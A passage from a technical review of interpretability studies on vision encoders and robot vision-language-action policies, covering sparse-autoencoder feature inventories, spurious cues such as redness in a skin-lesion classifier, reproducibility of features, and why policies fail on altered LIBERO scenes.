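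In the mug example, suppose the caption "a branded mug" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the image vector is compared with it directly. The similarity is (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1)/√10 = 0.82. Without the text feature, the image vector is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.60, so the text contributes 0.22. The approximation gives 0.17, which is close enough to show that the text matters.

To check the scores on real images, Dreyer and colleagues switched off the ten highest-scoring features one after another and measured how far the similarity to the correct class name fell. It fell much further than when they switched off active features in random order. Ranking features by activation alone was less reliable, because some strongly active features had no effect on the output or even lowered it.

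The researchers used two alarms to find features worth inspecting. One flags features that contribute a lot but match none of the expected names well. In practice, they searched for features with low naming scores and strong average activations, using activation as a proxy for contribution.

The other alarm looks for features that contribute much more than usual. For each feature, the researchers computed the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of its contribution on ordinary photos of a class. They flagged the feature on a new photo if

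$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

For example, a feature for construction machinery might contribute an average of 0.002 to the match between the word "crane" and photos of the birds, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If it contributes 0.030 on a photo of a building site, z is 7, which triggers the alarm.

A threshold of three standard deviations also produces false alarms. If contributions followed a normal distribution, each feature would exceed the threshold by chance 0.135% of the time. With 64 active features per image, there would be about one false alarm for every 12 images. Dreyer and colleagues therefore required a feature to be active on at least ten of the suspicious photos, then inspected the flagged features by hand.

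### What the alarms found in CLIP

The search for unexpected features found ones for clip art, video-game graphics, US states, image captions, watermarks, car logos and the round shape of the letter O and the digit 0. None of these is a fault in itself, though watermarks could become a shortcut, as phones did in the warehouse example.

For the other alarm, the team took photos that CLIP matched strongly with the wrong ImageNet class name, and looked for features that contributed more than they do on photos of the right class. They identified 76 cases involving words with several meanings, 78 involving compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 involving printed words and 57 involving spurious correlations. Their test set included 50 spurious correlations that other researchers had already published, and it is unclear whether the 57 include these. If they do, the team found only a few of the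 57 with the alarm.

Two thirds of these cases come from the wording of the class name rather than the image encoder. The text embedding of "crane", for example, covers both the bird and the machine, which causes trouble even though CLIP is not wrong to encode a construction crane. A robot such as OK-Robot, which uses CLIP's text encoder to match requests to objects, could make this mistake when asked for a "mouse". A VLA that takes only CLIP's image vectors and has its own language model would not inherit the mistake from CLIP.

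Longer class descriptions raised the area under the ROC curve for separating true photos from misleading ones by 0.135 for words with several meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns, but left it unchanged for spurious correlations. Compared with CLIP's own matching, linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings were much less affected by ambiguity and printed words, since they do not use the class name, but were more vulnerable to spurious correlations.

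### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on redness

Dreyer and colleagues studied one such correlation in WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photos of skin lesions. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to distinguish 3,629 photos of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from 4,000 photos of other lesions. Two of the features that contributed most to a "not melanoma" result responded to red or pink backgrounds.

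The team doubled the red values in the test photos to check whether the classifier used the colour. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness therefore made the classifier more likely to answer "not melanoma", and missing a melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm.

The correction resembles adding yellow squares at random to every class, but it works on the embeddings. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of harmless lesions with little redness from that of harmless lesions with a lot of it, which gave them a direction u for redness. They then retrained the classifier on altered embeddings:

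$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

where p is a random number between 0 and 1 and α was 0.5. Because the added redness had no connection with the diagnosis, the classifier learned to rely on it less. When the team reddened the test photos again, accuracy on melanoma fell by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

The experiment shows that the classifier used redness, but not that it used the background, because the team changed the colour of the whole photo, including the lesion, and identified the feature as a background feature by looking at examples. This matters because some melanomas are reddish. After the correction, one of the two features counted as weak evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds to the lesion itself. They tested no other encoder, so the case does not pass the three-part test of inheritance. WhyLesion-CLIP supplied a feature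 for redness, and the classifier learned to link redness with harmless lesions from its training photos.

### What dictionaries of DINOv2 contain

DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its features need not correspond to words. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2's 768-number vectors. They used 1.4 million ImageNet images and allowed about eight active features per vector. They then trained linear models to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth, and ranked the features by their average contribution to each task.

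The most important features for classification included some that the researchers call "Elsewhere" features. In a photo of a rabbit, such a feature is active in the surroundings but not on the rabbit. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the activity in the surroundings disappeared too, so the feature apparently encodes that a rabbit is in the picture but not in this patch. An engineer who saw it on a heatmap would probably mistake it for a background detector and conclude that the classifier relied on the grass.

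The 50 features most important for outlining objects were all active along edges, such as the outline of an animal's ears or a tower. To study depth, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from the images, for instance by blurring shadows, and recorded which features changed. Most of the features important for depth fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and soft changes of light, and to transitions between fine and coarse texture.

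Other features describe the photo as a whole. The version of DINOv2 in this study has four *registers*, extra vectors that do not correspond to any patch. Hundreds of features were active only in the registers and responded to motion blur, lighting, reflections, artistic style and lens effects such as wide-angle distortion. Three other features were active in every image and recorded only whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom.

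The edge and depth features are probably the most valuable to a robot arm, which has to locate a mug's edges and estimate its distance. A policy that judges distance partly from the shadow features could close the gripper in a different place under a new lamp if the lamp never moved in its training data. Motion blur and lens effects could become spurious features in the same way as camera traces, and position features could help a policy memorise where objects usually stand. These are inferences, because Fel and colleagues did not test a robot. A policy that receives only the patch vectors would not get the register features directly.

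*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes another dictionary of DINOv2, with 16,000 features. Some are more specialised, including one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals and one that is active on barbers but not on their customers.

### Do the names match what people see?

Testing a feature's name requires knowing what is in the image. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photos that people had labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and looked for the features whose activity best matched each label. They allowed up to three features per label because an SAE may split one attribute into several features, such as one for stripes and another for bellies.

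A match could still be a coincidence, so the team also used image-editing software to make pairs of photos that differ in one respect. For example, they removed a car from a street or made a bird's plain breast spotted. In the bird's case, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. If features switch on as expected in 50% of pairs and off as expected in 40%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 out of a possible 2.

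All the SAEs matched the labels much less closely than linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained information that the SAEs did not isolate as separate features. A larger dictionary did not solve the problem. For top-k SAEs on the bird photos, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edited photos peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The largest dictionary in the study had 4,096 entries, far fewer than the inventories of CLIP and DINOv2, which also learned from many more images. The results are therefore a reason for caution about those inventories, but they don't measure their quality.

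A feature's name is also a weak guide to which new images will activate it. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra information about a feature and asked which of two unfamiliar photos activated it more. They chose photos with similar embeddings but very different activations of that feature. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows the model's accuracy for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 on photos of birds and on ImageNet.

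| Information about the feature | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| High activation and redrawn images | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| High and low activation | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

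Images with low activation helped because they show what the feature ignores. If a feature responds to dense spots, the top images alone cannot show whether it needs dense spots or responds to any spots. To make the redrawn images, Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened a feature in the patch vectors and used a separate network to turn the changed vectors back into a picture. These images usually helped a little, but on ImageNet they sometimes made the predictions worse.

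The test left out features with more than 20% of their activity on the background, so the accuracy of their names is unknown. These features, such as watermarks or the colour of a wall, are among the most likely to become shortcuts.

Automatic quality scores cannot replace such tests. In Klotz and colleagues' study, one common score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and another was higher for an untrained SAE. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on DINOv2, SigLIP and a classification-trained ViT. Its SAEs reproduced at least 89% of the variation in the embeddings, but language models predicted the features' activity poorly from written explanations, with average correlations below 0.44. The two scores designed to measure interpretability directly did not agree. Some of these SAEs were unusually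 dense, with 20% or 50% of their features active at once, which may have made their features harder to explain than those in the CLIP inventory.

### Does the place where a feature is active show its cause?

Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active in one part of an image because of something in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a CLIP feature that they call "Despair". In one photo it was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation back to the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation and found that spilled pills elsewhere in the photo had caused it. The feature became active only when pills appeared together with a frowning face.

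The researchers tested their method by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the photo in order of importance. Adding the patches their method had traced restored a feature's activity faster than adding the patches where the feature had been most active. The researchers judged that about 14 of the first 100 features in layer 22 of the network were active in a different part of the image from the patches that caused the activity. With so few features, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. Such features were rare before layer 9, so heatmaps are more trustworthy for early layers than for the late ones that most systems use.

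Some features also change location when the image is cropped slightly differently. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped the same photo twice, one patch apart, and compared each CLIP feature's activity in the area the crops shared. Many features stayed on the same object, but others jumped to a different place although the pixels were identical. Those that jumped tended to carry information about the whole scene. A feature named "dog" might therefore combine evidence from the entire animal or respond only to fur, and we can't tell which from its name. For a robot with a moving camera, a heatmap of a scene-wide feature could change from frame to frame while the scene stays the same.

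### Would a second training run find the same features?

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* measures the difference by pairing each entry of one dictionary with an entry of the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, with 1 meaning that the dictionaries are identical. Top-k SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored about 0.54. Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly half the features reappear and half are new, though the average could be the same if most pairs were moderately similar.

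Their remedy is to require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings, or to lie close to one. This raised the score to 0.93. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the runs with this method began with the same dictionary, so they were perfectly similar before training started. When they gave the runs different starting dictionaries in a language model, the dictionaries converged more slowly with the new method than with an ordinary top-k SAE. After 50 million tokens of training, the average distance between matching entries was about 0.35 with the new method and 0.17 with the ordinary SAE. The objection also applies to the inventory in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which used the same method to get a stable dictionary. Its features may be real, but a different starting dictionary might have produced a noticeably different list.

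Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what features do. Li trained five SAEs from different starts on the same layer, removed a feature found by one of them, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then removed the matching feature of another SAE, recorded the change δ′, and computed

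$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

over 500 images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but only half as large would just pass, since (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Matching pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
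| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li matched features with those of an SAE whose directions had stayed random, or shuffled the matches, so the recurring features are not an accident of the method. But even in the best case, more than 40% of the features did not recur in all five dictionaries. Smaller dictionaries seem more reproducible, since a larger dictionary of 6,144 features for the same DINOv2 layer had a pass rate of only 41%.

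A feature that does not recur across runs may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that in language models, different runs produce different directions but cover much the same subspaces. For example, in a two-dimensional subspace, one run might represent a photo with the features "red" and "round", and another with "red and round" and "red but not round". Both pairs carry the same information, but a count of features would differ, and so would the effect of removing one.

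*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), another study of language models, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting weights. On a test that used five features at a time to recognise a property, the partly random versions scored within 3% to 8% of the fully trained ones. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the encoder uses. Li's comparison of effects is more demanding, since SAEs with random directions failed it completely.

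### What an inventory can and cannot certify

An inventory can show that an encoder responds to something unexpected, if deliberately changing the image confirms the response. This meets only the first condition of the three-part test.

No inventory can prove that a feature is absent. The DINOv2 dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, and Li's SigLIP dictionaries leave about 10%. A faint feature could lie entirely in that remainder, like the logo in the example with k = 1. The CLIP inventory also covers only the class token after the last block, while most VLAs use the patch vectors. Both inventories come from ImageNet photos, so they are unlikely to include a feature that varies only in images from a robot's wrist camera.

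Some features would be hard to recognise even if the inventory listed them separately. Many encoders record JPEG quality, but if an SAE isolated a feature for it, the top images might show a bridge, a cake and a horse, with no visible similarity. The naming method would assign the closest object name, and the feature would be hard to distinguish from the thousands of incoherent ones. A researcher could identify it by recompressing the same photos and recording which activations change, but would only think to do this if they already suspected compression.

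An inventory describes only one set of weights. If a team freezes SigLIP, a dictionary trained on the released model still applies to its robot. If the team fine-tunes the encoder, the features may change, so the team needs a new dictionary, trained on the fine-tuned encoder or, as some researchers have done, on the robot policy itself.

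## Robot policies that fail when the scene changes: encoder or robot data?

VLAs that succeed more than 90% of the time on the LIBERO benchmark can fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. Either the encoder's embeddings do not record the new position accurately enough, or the policy has learned the old position from its robot data. Most of the evidence points to the robot data, although training on that data can also damage the encoder.

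### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO simulates a robot arm that handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The Goal suite sets different goals in one shared scene, Object varies the item to pick up, Spatial tests spatial relations, and LIBERO-10 mixes all of these in longer tasks. The standard training set contains 1,693 recordings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) count only about 20 visual environments in it, so a policy can score well by learning a few layouts.

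Other researchers have altered the benchmark to expose this. LIBERO-PRO moves objects and changes instructions. Grant and colleagues report that when objects moved slightly, OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to 0% success on every task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. LIBERO-Plus also changes the camera position, lighting, background and image noise. The table shows success rates from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) for policies that use only the main camera.

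| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |

All three policies use SigLIP and DINOv2, so the choice of encoder cannot explain why OpenVLA almost stops working under new lighting while OpenVLA-OFT loses less than 20 points. The encoders could contribute to the failure all three share when the camera moves. But moving the camera also changes where every object appears in the image, and robot data recorded from one viewpoint contains no examples of that change.

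### Replaying one task's activity during another

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's internal activity represents an object or a path to a fixed place. They recorded the activity while a policy completed task A. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B, and at every time step they overwrote part of its activity with the recording from A. The robot should go to the object in scene B if the recorded activity represents the object, or repeat the movement from task A if it represents a path.

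In π0.5, they overwrote activity in the action expert, a smaller transformer that turns the language model's activity into movements. To classify the result at each time step t, they compared the robot's action a_t with the actions from the two original tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

Suppose task A calls for a movement to the right, (1, 0), and task B for a movement forward, (0, 1). If the robot moves along (0.8, 0.6), the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6. Their difference, Δ, is 0.2, so this step counts for task A. The researchers treated differences of up to 0.05 as ties and left them out. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases that count for task A.

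| Policy | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 comes from 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA's rate of 52.1% is close to chance, because a movement unrelated to either task would be closer to the old movement in about half the cases. When Grant and colleagues injected random activity of the same strength into π0.5, the override rate was 45.5%. For SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, injecting the old task's activity therefore stopped the new task without reliably bringing back the old one. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when they overwrote only the action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote only the language model. X-VLA's rate is also less certain, because 60% of its steps were ties.

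The team repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm controlled by π0.5, using two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the block-stacking activity injected, the arm tried to stack blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to move the toy. When the activity and instruction were swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The team then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position and released there, sometimes holding the wrong block and sometimes holding nothing.

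Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies fail when objects move because they store movements tied to fixed coordinates. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In π0.5, they replaced the activity in the last two of the expert's 18 layers for all 50 upcoming actions. Very little computation follows those layers, so the injection nearly plays back finished movements. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from which π0.5 starts each movement. A playback would go to the object's old position even if the policy had originally found that position by looking. Without the injection, the same policy went to the displaced object.

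Removing the instruction gives more direct evidence, because it leaves the network untouched.

| Policy | Object suite, with instruction | Object suite, without | Goal suite, with instruction | Goal suite, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

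In the Object suite, the visible objects often reveal the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction. In the Goal suite, where every task starts from the same scene, success collapses without one. When π0.5 was instructed *not* to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The robot data can explain this pattern without any fault in the encoder, because training doesn't push the policy to use the words when the image already determines the right movement. SmolVLA is an exception, since its success on the Object suite fell from 89.2% to zero without the instruction.

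However, these experiments don't rule out the encoder as a cause of the failures. Grant and colleagues intervened in the language models and action generators, but not in the vision encoder. Their five VLAs differ in size and training as well as in encoder, so comparing them doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

### Features tied to single recordings

Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for memorisation. They trained SAEs on four layers of π0.5's language model, four layers of its action expert and five layers of OpenVLA's language model. At each time step, they averaged the vectors for all the image patches and words into a single vector.

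They call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event in many recordings, such as a gripper closing on an object. A *memorised* feature responds to one recording or a narrow group of similar ones. The team labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to label the rest. For LIBERO, the classifier is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

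where σ turns the score into a probability. The variable o is how many times the feature switches on per recording, averaged over the recordings in which it is active, and c is the share of recordings in which it is active. Its average peak strength is a, and ℓ is the average length of a burst as a fraction of the recording. A grasping feature with o = 2, c = 0.99, a = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.1 gets a probability of 0.80. A feature that stays on for most of a few similar recordings (o = 1, c = 0.02, a = 0.1, ℓ = 0.9) gets 0.07.

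| Policy's language model | Recordings analysed | Tasks | Features classed as memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 428 | 10 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 1,693 | 40 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 2,000 | 1,545 | 89.2% |

DROID is a larger and more varied dataset, with about 75,000 recordings from real homes, offices and laboratories. Swann and colleagues analysed a sample of these recordings. Memorised features were less common in the policy trained on DROID.

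The high percentages partly reflect the classifier. One LIBERO feature responds to the arm's starting position and is active in 73% of recordings, so Swann and colleagues consider it general. But it switches on only once per recording, and the formula gives it 0.27. With the weights the team fitted for DROID, the same four numbers would give 0.64, and the feature would count as general. Using two classifiers may therefore explain some of the difference between the two datasets. The SAE could also cause some of the memorisation. Its dictionary for a layer of π0.5's language model has 2,048 entries, more than the number of LIBERO recordings, so single recordings could have their own entries.

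Swann and colleagues confirmed in simulation that two general features affect behaviour. When they strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the arm moved above the object and hovered there. When they strengthened a carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. Strengthening memorised features had mixed effects, so it is less clear how much those features contribute to failures.

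The researchers also briefly examined the vision encoder. They trained an SAE on the original SigLIP, which had never been trained on robot data, and compared its features with those of π0.5 during one recording. SigLIP's features were active much more of the time and did not switch on at events such as grasps. They conclude that the policy's interpretable features came from robot training. That is plausible for features that mark the stages of a grasp, but a visual comparison on one recording cannot rule out that SigLIP contributed to the memorised features. An encoder that represents the background in detail makes it easy for a policy to recognise a particular recording.

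### How robot training changes the encoder

Fine-tuning on robot data degrades some of an encoder's pretrained features. Grover and colleagues kept one of OpenVLA's two encoders frozen, which raised the model's success rate in simulation by about 20 points. OpenVLA already had two encoders, so the gain did not come from a larger network.

Their other results show that a frozen encoder does not solve every problem. OpenVLA succeeded in 35.0% of runs in scenes like its training data and in 55.5% once the researchers removed the background, so something in the background had been lowering its success rate. Their full method combined a frozen encoder with a different way of writing the policy's movements and added questions about images to the training. It scored 78.5% with the background and 76.4% without it. A version without the frozen encoder scored almost the same, 78.2% and 76.2%, so the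 other two changes must have removed most of the sensitivity to the background. The frozen encoder helped more when the team reworded the instruction to pick up a can, where the policy scored 84.5% with it and 62.5% without it. It did not help when they reworded an instruction to move one object near another, where the scores were 78.2% with it and 82.1% without it.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, came closer to isolating the encoder. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, then changed the instruction. A policy trained only to put bread on a plate, for example, often reached for the bread again when told to pick up an apple. The team calls this *lock-in*. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

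$$L = L_{\text{robot}} + \lambda \lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2$$

Here L_robot is the usual error on the demonstrations, θ_v are the encoder's current weights, θ_v^pre are its pretrained weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, this penalty pulls them towards their pretrained values. The encoder can still adapt, but only where a change lowers L_robot by more than it raises the penalty.

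The researchers also trained one version with the encoder frozen and another with no penalty. All three used the same demonstrations and correction to the movements at run time. The table shows their total results for two tasks with objects in new places and seven with new instructions.

| Encoder during fine-tuning | Objects in new places | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 13 of 40 | 18 of 140 |
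| Frozen | 20 of 40 | 68 of 140 |
| Penalised for changing | 31 of 40 | 106 of 140 |

The robot data and the original encoder were the same in each case, so the differences must come from what fine-tuning did to the encoder. The policy did better when its encoder stayed closer to the pretrained one, so the fault was not inherited. The narrow robot data caused the failures, partly by damaging the encoder. Freezing the encoder completely worked less well than applying the penalty, which fits the evidence from *VLM4VLA* that pretrained embeddings lack something needed for control.

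Grant and colleagues dispute this explanation. They point out that linear probes on the late layers of their policies identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy, and conclude that the fault lies later, in the part that generates actions. But the probes do not test whether the encoder still separates apples from bread, and a policy can retain the instruction perfectly even if its encoder no longer does.

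Both explanations may be partly right. Huang and colleagues also tested the penalty without the run-time correction. When the new instruction named a different object or swapped the objects' roles, the policy succeeded in 50 of 60 runs. When the instruction named a different place, such as the right cup instead of the left one or a door with a different label, the policy failed in all 80 runs. Protecting the encoder was enough to redirect the robot to another object, but not to another place. This result fits the idea that later layers learn a path, and it doesn't depend on injected activity.

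A penalty that preserves an encoder's knowledge of apples will probably also preserve hidden features, such as traces of cameras and compression.

### Testing which parts of the image affect the action

A heatmap of a policy's attention shows where the network gathers information, but not whether that information changes the robot's movements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed a test based on interventions. The software blurs random parts of the camera image and measures how far the predicted action changes. After N random masks, the *Interventional Significance Score* (ISS) of region i is

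$$\text{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - m_i^{(k)}\big)\, \lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

where m_i^(k) is 1 if the region stays sharp in mask k and 0 if the software blurs it, and p is the probability that a region stays sharp. The action for the original image is a*, and â_k is the action for the masked one. The score is the average change in the action when the region is blurred.

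Suppose the image has only two regions, a cup and a shadow, and p is 0.5. Four masks cover all the combinations. The squared change in the action is 0 with nothing blurred, 0.09 with only the cup blurred, 0.01 with only the shadow blurred and 0.10 with both blurred. The cup's score is (0.09 + 0.10)/2 = 0.095, and the shadow's is (0.01 + 0.10)/2 = 0.055. The ranking is right, but the shadow's score is too high for its small effect because one of the two masks that blur it also blurs the cup. The scores are therefore better for ranking regions than for measuring how much each one matters.

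The *Nuisance Mass Ratio* (NMR) then measures how many of the most influential regions are irrelevant to the task:

$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}\right]$$

H_k is the top k% of regions by score, and Ω_nuis covers the background, reflections and objects irrelevant to the task. Ω_nuis excludes the robot, the task's objects and the surfaces that support them. If H_k contains 20 regions and 5 of them are in Ω_nuis, for example on the back wall, the ratio for that image is 0.25.

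Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59.1% of runs on the familiar tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks and five random seeds, it did worse on tasks where irrelevant regions had more influence on its actions (the correlation between NMR@10 and success rate was −0.77).

This correlation makes the ratio a useful warning sign, but it does not show that the irrelevant regions caused the failures. Unfamiliar tasks could independently lower the success rate and make the policy's actions more sensitive to everything in view. The researchers chose the 10% cutoff from five because it gave the strongest correlation, and they tested only one policy. A stronger test would compare several policies on the same task, or reduce the ratio through training and check whether success improves.

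ISS reflected changes in behaviour better than attention did. When the team altered irrelevant parts of the image, changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This comparison somewhat favours ISS because ISS is calculated from actions.

The test takes about 5.2 seconds per time step, 66 times as long as choosing an action, so it suits analysis after a run rather than monitoring during one. It can also mislead when there are two good ways to act. If the arm can pass a box on either side, a harmless blur might switch it from one side to the other and produce a large score. Outside simulation, someone also has to mark which regions are irrelevant.

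The main limit of ISS for studying inheritance is that it covers the whole path from image to action, so a high score for the back wall could arise in the encoder or in any later layer. The method is also not suited to compression or camera traces, because they are spread over the whole image and the blur would partly erase them.

### Removing spurious cues

Kim and colleagues tested whether a policy uses the camera's viewpoint to decide which task to do. They trained policies on LIBERO recordings in which one group of tasks always appeared from the left and another always from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, an ordinary VLA never completed the task it was told to do, and in 73% of runs it carried out a task from the group recorded from that viewpoint in training. The same failure could occur if two laboratories recorded different tasks with different cameras, although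 a change of viewpoint is far more visible than a camera trace.

Their method, DILL, trains two video encoders on recordings in which the researchers have altered the viewpoint, background, camera settings or image quality. One encoder learns to give similar vectors for the same clip under different alterations, so its output describes the task. The other learns to give similar vectors for different clips under the same alteration, so its output describes the appearance. While the policy trains, it has to predict the task vector for the next few frames, and a further loss discourages it from keeping information about appearance. The robot doesn't need either encoder after training.

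With DILL, success after the viewpoint swap rose from zero to 58%, and the share of runs in which the robot did the task associated with the viewpoint fell to 5%. When the policy instead predicted vectors that mixed task and appearance, success stayed at zero, so predicting the future was not enough by itself. On LIBERO-Plus, DILL scored 68.4% to 70.0% across the four visual changes. A similar policy trained on the same altered recordings without DILL's losses averaged 38.2%.

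On a real robot, DILL also raised success with swapped viewpoints from 29.7% to 80.2%. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter that the extra encoders had not been trained on, success rose from 64.0% to 82.0%. DILL's main weakness was its accuracy in familiar scenes. It scored 81.6% on the original LIBERO, compared with 95.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, although the comparison policy without DILL's losses scored only 82.0%. The method targets only cues in how a scene looks, such as its viewpoint, background or image quality. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still pick up other biases from its data, such as the usual layout of the objects.

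Other methods leave the policy's weights alone and correct its actions as it runs. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the policy twice, once on the original image o and once on a copy ô with the target object painted out. They then favour actions that depend on the object:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi(a \mid o) \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

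Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.4 to reaching for a mug and 0.6 to reaching for the corner where the mug usually stood. With the mug painted out, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. If α is 1, the new weights are 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 for the mug and 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4 for the corner. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.8 for the mug and 0.2 for the corner.

In simulation, this raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. With automatic object detection, success at closing a drawer rose from 47.3% to 73.3% for OpenVLA but fell from 31.0% to 21.0% for Octo, a smaller policy. The method also needs a detector or a person to mark the right object at the start, and a detector could mark the wrong one.

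The run-time correction of Huang and colleagues contrasts two instructions instead of two images. At each step in generating a movement, the policy computes a direction v⁻ for the instruction it was trained on and v⁺ for the new one, and combines them:

$$v = v^- + w\,(v^+ - v^-)$$

Suppose positive numbers mean a movement to the right. A policy trained to fetch the right-hand cup gives 1.0 for the old instruction and 0.7 for "left cup", so the arm still goes right. With w = 5, the result is 1.0 + 5 × (−0.3) = −0.5, and the arm goes left. The method amplifies whatever small response to the new instruction remains. In the four tasks that called for a different place, policies whose encoder had been free to change succeeded in 0 of 80 runs with this method, while those with the penalised encoder succeeded in 51 of 80.

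### How to locate the fault

None of these studies replaced the vision encoder while keeping everything else the same. A team can find out where a failure comes from by training versions of its policy with different encoders on the same recordings, with the same instructions and number of training steps.

1. **Choose one change that causes the failure.** For example, move the mug 5 cm and leave the camera, lighting and instruction as they were. Measure success with the mug in its original and its new position.
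2. **Vary how the encoder trains.** Train one policy with the encoder frozen, one with it free to change and one with a penalty for changing.
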